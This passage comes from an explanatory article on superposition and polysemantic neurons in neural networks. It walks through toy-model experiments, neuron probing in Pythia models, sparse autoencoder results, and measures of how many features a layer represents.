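x·y = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

For 3 and 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Neurons that help compute the squares of the sum and the difference respond to both x and y, although there are only two features. One could equally say that the sum and the difference are the real features, in which case the neurons aren't mixed. This explanation works better for related quantities than for unrelated things like cats and cars.

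*Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte et al., 2023) showed that mixed responses can arise by accident. The random initial weights make one neuron respond slightly more than the others to a given feature, and training can amplify this difference until that neuron represents the feature. If the same neuron starts with the strongest response to both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

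They demonstrated this in a small autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features. Training penalised the absolute size of the activations. Each weight grows in proportion to its size, but the penalty shrinks all of them by the same amount. If growth is 10% per step and the penalty is 0.02, a weight of 0.5 gains 0.03, while a weight of 0.1 loses 0.01. Large weights keep growing and small ones keep shrinking until each feature depends on one neuron.

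If two features have their largest weights on the same neuron and both weights are positive, each feature produces a false signal for the other, and training pushes them apart. If one weight is positive and the other negative, the false signal is negative and the final ReLU removes it, so training doesn't push them apart.

We can estimate the number of mixed neurons by counting pairs of features. 256 features form 32,640 pairs, and with 1,024 neurons, each pair has a 1 in 1,024 chance of starting on the same neuron. About 32 pairs should therefore collide, half of them with opposite signs, so about 16 neurons should end up mixed. In experiments with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons, the results closely matched this calculation. It takes more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one.

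The experiment shows that mixed neurons don't prove a network is short of space, but its conditions make accidental mixing more likely. Its inputs never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron didn't hurt the network's performance. A commenter on the post predicted that mixing would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters but considered it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely coincide. The experiment's penalty on activations is also uncommon in practice, though *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later version of the work, found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect.

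*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studied small networks with 512 features and found signs that neurons mix features both by accident and because there are too few neurons. When the networks had more than 512 neurons, those whose starting values discouraged mixing had more neurons that responded to a single feature, and they performed better than networks that started in the usual way, so the usual starting values had led to unnecessary mixing. When the networks had far fewer neurons than features, the more mixed networks performed better.

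Some neurons may only appear mixed because of how researchers test them. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that make a neuron in a language model look mixed sometimes share a word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and loans might be detecting the word, not two unrelated subjects.

The drop in performance in the softmax experiment is better evidence for superposition than neurons with mixed responses alone. If features were merely rotated, or had landed on the same neurons by accident, lining them up with separate neurons should have barely affected performance. Instead, the models performed like much smaller ones until LayerNorm let weak, spread-out signals through again. Elhage and colleagues considered this the first real evidence for superposition over the other explanations, though only circumstantial. They had originally added LayerNorm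 because they thought the new function might disturb the scale of the activations and make training harder, and this problem could still explain part of the drop.

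## Has superposition been found in trained networks?

Nobody knew which features the language models in the softmax experiment represented. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had made up. They therefore knew how many features there were, how often each one appeared and how much it mattered.

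### Five features in two dimensions

Each input x is a list of numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, so h is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each multiplied by its strength. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU. Training minimises the total of

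I_i·(x_i − x′_i)²

over all features and inputs, where I_i is the importance of feature i.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of different importance in only two dimensions, and the arrangement it learned depended on how sparse the features were. When the features were almost always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed two pairs, and the two features in each pair had opposite directions. At 90%, all five features had directions, which pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

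The ReLU makes the second and third arrangements possible. Without it, a network achieves the lowest loss by representing only as many features as it has dimensions, however rare the features are, because interference from any extra feature would increase the loss more than representing that feature would reduce it.

We can check how well the pentagon works by hand. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.309, while all other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.809. Let every direction have length one, and let the bias be −0.309, just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours. If one feature is present at full strength, its own reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its neighbours read 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two get negative values, which ReLU sets to zero. Other combinations work out as follows:

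| Features present | Readings |
|---|---|
| One | 0.69 for that feature, 0 for the rest |
| Two neighbours | 1 for both, 0 for the rest |
| Two that are 144° apart | 0 for both, 0.31 for the feature between them |
| All five | 0 for all |

In the third row, the output for each of the two present features is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which becomes zero. The absent feature between them overlaps with both, so its output is 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309. When all five features are present, their directions cancel completely and every output is zero.

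The pentagon is therefore a good arrangement only if features seldom occur together. If each feature is present in 10% of inputs, 92% of inputs contain at most one, and only 3.6% consist of two features 144 degrees apart. The low reading of 0.69 is easier to fix, and trained networks do so by making the directions slightly longer to offset the bias. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, the reading for a single feature at full strength is 1.

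Suppose that all five features matter equally and are always either absent or at full strength. When each feature is present 10% of the time, the longer pentagon has an average squared error of 0.11, summed over the features. The error is 0.27 if two features get perpendicular directions and the other three are always guessed to be at their average. When each feature is present half the time, the pentagon has the larger error, at 1.51 compared with 0.75 for the perpendicular directions.

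Training doesn't always find the best arrangement of features. In two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the version with the lowest loss.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, repeated many of the experiments with their own code. The Redwood group found that the conditions for superposition depend a good deal on the activation function. Tom McGrath at DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly and found an arrangement the original study had missed. In this arrangement, two features that are both common and important can share the same direction, so the network can't distinguish them.

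Small networks with a ReLU can almost certainly learn superposition. But the researchers gave these networks fewer dimensions than features and trained them to reconstruct every feature. A language model only has to predict the next token, and nobody knows how many features it needs for that.

### Larger toy networks

The polygons also appear with more features. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

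D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here W_i is the feature's direction, Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a value of 1, and each feature in an opposed pair has a value of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so each feature has a value of 1/2.5 = 2/5, which is two dimensions divided equally among five features.

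The measured values clustered at such fractions, including 2/3, for three features in a triangle, and 3/4, for four features in a tetrahedron, as well as 1/2 and 2/5. The network had divided its 30 dimensions among small groups of features, each group perpendicular to the others, so a feature could interfere only with others in its own group.

Changes between arrangements could be abrupt. When the researchers made one feature of a pentagon rarer than the rest, the others gradually moved into its space. Beyond a certain point, the pentagon was no longer the best arrangement, so the rare feature disappeared and the remaining four formed two opposed pairs. The researchers thought the geometry looked almost too elegant to be true and might be partly a quirk of their model.

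Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the same model with 10,000 features, of which an average of 50 were present at a time. In narrow networks, some features had directions of about the same length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though all the features were equally common and equally important. Wider networks represented more features, until at a critical width every feature had a direction. At every width they tried, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

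For n features with E present on average, the critical width grows roughly in proportion to

E·log(n/E)

which is about 265 for these numbers, times a constant of order one. This is the same formula that compressed sensing gives for the number of measurements. The theory behind it treats the directions as nearly random and the interference as random noise, and its predictions matched the trained networks well. Superposition on this scale can therefore be described without any pentagons or tetrahedra.

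Extra dimensions reduce the loss only slightly until the model reaches the critical width, after which the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width, as Liu and colleagues predicted in 2025. They proposed that superposition partly explains why larger language models make better predictions, since a wider model has more room to keep its features from interfering. Guo and colleagues tested only the toy model, so their results don't show how much of the improvement in real language models comes from reduced interference.

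All these networks only store features and read them back. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the obvious method uses two neurons for each feature, and 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 features. When the features were rare, the networks used superposition to compute the absolute values of more features than they had neurons, with some error.

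Many of the neurons in these networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Someone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would think it had a single meaning. The neuron for "left" and "right" in the softmax experiment showed a similar pattern, because some unrelated text also activated it weakly.

### Three neurons for "social security"

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in language models, starting with features they could label in advance. They studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, they trained probes that could use at most k neurons from one MLP layer, and varied k to see how many neurons a probe needed.

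They expected early layers to use superposition for compound words. A model receives "social security" as two separate tokens, so it has to work out that together they have a special meaning. There are far too many such phrases for each to have its own neuron. But only one pair of tokens can have just ended at any position in a text, so two of these features are never present at once, which is when the pentagon works best.

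The researchers tested 21 compound words, comparing each with pairs that contained only one of its two words. For every compound, they found many single neurons that separated it from those pairs almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many different unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", among many other things. When the researchers searched ten billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest activations came from a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

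Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that responded to "social security" but mostly not to either word when it was paired with another. Each neuron also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of the three activations was higher for "social security" than for practically anything else in the text. They believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

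A probe may need several neurons even when there is no superposition. A model might represent "living female footballer" with three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing football. A probe limited to one neuron would do badly and a probe with three would do well, although each neuron has one clear meaning. The three "social security" neurons don't fit this explanation easily, because they also respond to unrelated phrases. But the researchers did not switch them off, so we don't know how much the model relies on their sum.

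Gurnee and colleagues also looked for indirect signs of superposition in the weights. Suppose 36 features share a plane at intervals of 10 degrees. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.985, so a neuron that should output 1 for its own feature and 0 for the neighbours has to multiply the dot product by about 66 and subtract about 65. For the pentagon, the corresponding numbers are only 1.45 and 0.45. Tightly packed features therefore need large weights and large negative biases. They found this combination mainly in the early layers, and estimated that roughly the first quarter of a model's MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. Large weights could have other causes, so this evidence supports the compound-word result but would not be convincing alone.

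Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to represent one thing each, such as French text, code in the language Go, or US patent documents. In the smallest model, switching off the French neuron increased the loss on French text by an average of 8% and had little effect on other text. In the largest model, switching off one such neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%. It makes sense for these features to have their own neurons, because a language, unlike a phrase, is present throughout a passage, so any interference with it would affect many predictions.

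The researchers warn that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because a very rare second meaning is unlikely to show up in a sample of text. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, which could be part of the same feature or a slightly different one.

### From single features to a whole layer

A probe can find only the features that researchers think to label, but sparse autoencoders don't need labels. They do sparse coding on a network's activations, as Arora and colleagues did on word vectors, but use a small network to compute the coefficients. Its first layer computes how strongly each of a large set of features is present, and its second adds up the features' directions, weighted by these coefficients, to rebuild the original activations. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features,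 so only a few are active at a time.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge first tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data. In 2022, Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* reported that the method recovered features almost identical to those used to generate the data. The team's first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, perhaps because the autoencoders were too small or trained too briefly.

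Results improved the next year. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues reported that the features they found in language models scored higher on automated measures of interpretability than those from comparable methods. They also located the features responsible for a particular behaviour more precisely.

Anthropic's researchers first hoped to train language models without superposition, as in the softmax experiment. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Monosemanticity* why they gave this up. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons still had mixed meanings.

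They give a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose each text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly after A, but otherwise three tokens are equally likely. Its average loss is ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss, even though there is no superposition.

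Bricken and colleagues took an ordinary transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion of that layer's activation vectors. They chose autoencoders partly because a more powerful algorithm might extract features that the transformer itself can't use. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as one at recovering features.

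Most of their analysis concerns an autoencoder with 4,096 features. One responded to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text. Of the tokens that activated this feature, 81% were in Arabic script. The share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active. Subtracting the feature from the layer made the transformer worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding it at a high value made the transformer produce them.

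No single neuron matched the Arabic feature. Its direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also trained a second transformer from different random weights and decomposed it in the same way. They found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature in the first transformer. The feature is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

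### How readable are the other features?

The researchers had picked the Arabic feature because it was easy to check. To see whether the other features were as interpretable, one of them scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. Earlier studies had concentrated on the strongest activations, but he divided the activation range of each feature or neuron into 11 equal intervals and judged whether one explanation fitted the examples in each. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons, which means that he couldn't suggest an explanation for a typical neuron.

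They also had Anthropic's language model Claude read examples of text that activated a feature or neuron, write an explanation, and use the explanation to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were much better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the same explanations to judge which tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

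Explanations fitted strong activations better than weak ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some of the directions they found may be at a slight angle to the right ones, so other features still contribute to the weak activations.

Readable features could still leave out much of what the layer does, so the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The transformer kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. The largest autoencoder raised this to 94.5%, but it used 32 times as many features. The remaining loss may come from a long tail of rare features that each add very little.

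In 2024, researchers applied the method to commercial models. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet and that OpenAI had similar success with GPT-4. It also cites experiments in which changing features altered a model's behaviour in predictable ways.

### Would a random network do as well?

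These results seem to show far more readable features than neurons in a layer, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But some of these results may not depend on training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. The usual measures of quality were broadly similar for random and trained transformers, across different model sizes and layers.

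Bricken and colleagues had run a similar test and come to a different conclusion. They shuffled the numbers within each of their transformer's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the resulting network's activations. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find convincing explanations for them.

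The two results may be compatible. An untrained transformer already gives each token its own random vector. These vectors overlap only a little, so the tokens are in a sense in superposition, and an autoencoder can recover their directions. An explanation such as "the word 'span'" would then predict a feature's activations very well, even though the network has learned nothing. A high automated score is therefore weak evidence that training produced a feature, unless the features of a random network score much lower.

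The effects of features on a model's output are more informative. The autoencoder learns only from a layer's activations, not from what the transformer later does with them. The direction it found for Arabic text also makes Arabic characters more likely in the output. The autoencoder could not have selected for that effect, so it must come from the transformer's trained weights. Finding the same feature in two trained transformers is weaker evidence, because both learned from the same text and would reflect any pattern in it.

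It is also hard to say how many features there are. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. An autoencoder with 4,096 features had three for base64, and one with 16,384 had many more. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suspect that there is an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small autoencoder merges each cluster into a single feature. That would make the exact size of the autoencoder less important. But features may keep splitting indefinitely. As with the atoms of word vectors, the researchers chose the number of features, so finding 4,096 in a layer of 512 neurons doesn't by itself establish superposition.

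### Features that need more than one dimension

In both the toy model and the autoencoder, each feature has one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) reported that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They also found that models use these circles to calculate, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

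A circle of this kind is easy to mistake for superposition, because seven days spaced equally around it look like seven features sharing two dimensions, much like the five in the pentagon. An autoencoder can give each day its own direction, with only one active at a time. But the days have to be in calendar order, because moving forward by a day is a rotation, whereas the pentagon's features are unrelated and any two could be swapped without making a difference. Treating the days as seven separate features would leave out their circular order, which the model uses in its calculations.

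At least one apparent exception to linear representation disappeared when the features were defined differently. Researchers had trained a transformer on the moves of random but legal games of Othello. A nonlinear probe could recover from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, but a linear probe could not. Elhage and colleagues print a comment by Neel Nanda, who found that a linear probe works if it distinguishes the current player's pieces from the opponent's. This description of the board is more useful to the model because it predicts moves for both colours. Changing the activations along the linear probe's directions made the model output moves that were legal on the altered board.

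For the days of the week, there is no equally natural substitute. We could treat the two coordinates of the circle as separate features, each with its own direction, but neither would have a clear meaning without the other. Methods that look for single directions can still find a circle, since all its points lie in a plane, but someone has to notice that the directions belong together.

Other doubts are about usefulness. In 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that features from sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. This doesn't show that the models lack superposition, because the autoencoder may have found only some of the model's features, or divided harmful intent among many narrower ones. A probe also has the advantage of being trained on labelled examples of what it has to detect. But if the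 features really are the units a model uses, one would hope for better results on such a task.

### Counting features per neuron

In the toy model, anyone can count the features in W. For real networks, Bereska and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't require knowing the true features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each feature's share, p_i, of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is

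F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i·ln p_i

H is the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly the activation is distributed across features. Four features with equal shares count as four, but if one has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, they count as only 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. A value above 1 means that the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

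In toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model Gurnee and colleagues studied, the measure was highest in the early MLP layers and then declined. This is good support for their earlier result, because they had relied on phrases and weights rather than an autoencoder.

In networks trained on small algorithmic tasks, the number of effective features did not exceed the number of neurons. Bereska and colleagues think this is because the inputs to such tasks aren't sparse, which fits the toy model. Some of these networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn a general rule, a change known as grokking. The number of effective features fell sharply at that point.

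Dropout also reduced superposition, which is surprising because Zhou and colleagues found that it left far fewer readable units in an image network. The networks were different, but the findings suggest that less superposition doesn't always make neurons easier to read. Dropout encourages a network to store the same information in several neurons, and this redundancy can give each neuron a mix of meanings even when there are few features.

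The researchers also tested an idea from *Toy Models of Superposition*, that interference between features makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to cause mistakes. If the idea is right, training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. The training did reduce it on difficult tasks or in networks with little capacity. But on simple tasks in networks with capacity to spare, the training increased the number of effective features and still made the networks more robust, so superposition can't be the whole explanation for their vulnerability.

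The measure has the same problems as the autoencoders it uses. If a feature with a 40% share splits into two features with 20% each, the entropy and the count both rise, although the network hasn't changed. Bereska and colleagues report that the count levels off as the autoencoder grows, provided the penalty on activation is suitable. The results for random transformers raise another problem, because an autoencoder that finds many features in an untrained network would also give that network a high count. Comparing each trained network with a copy that has random weights would show how much of the superposition comes from training.
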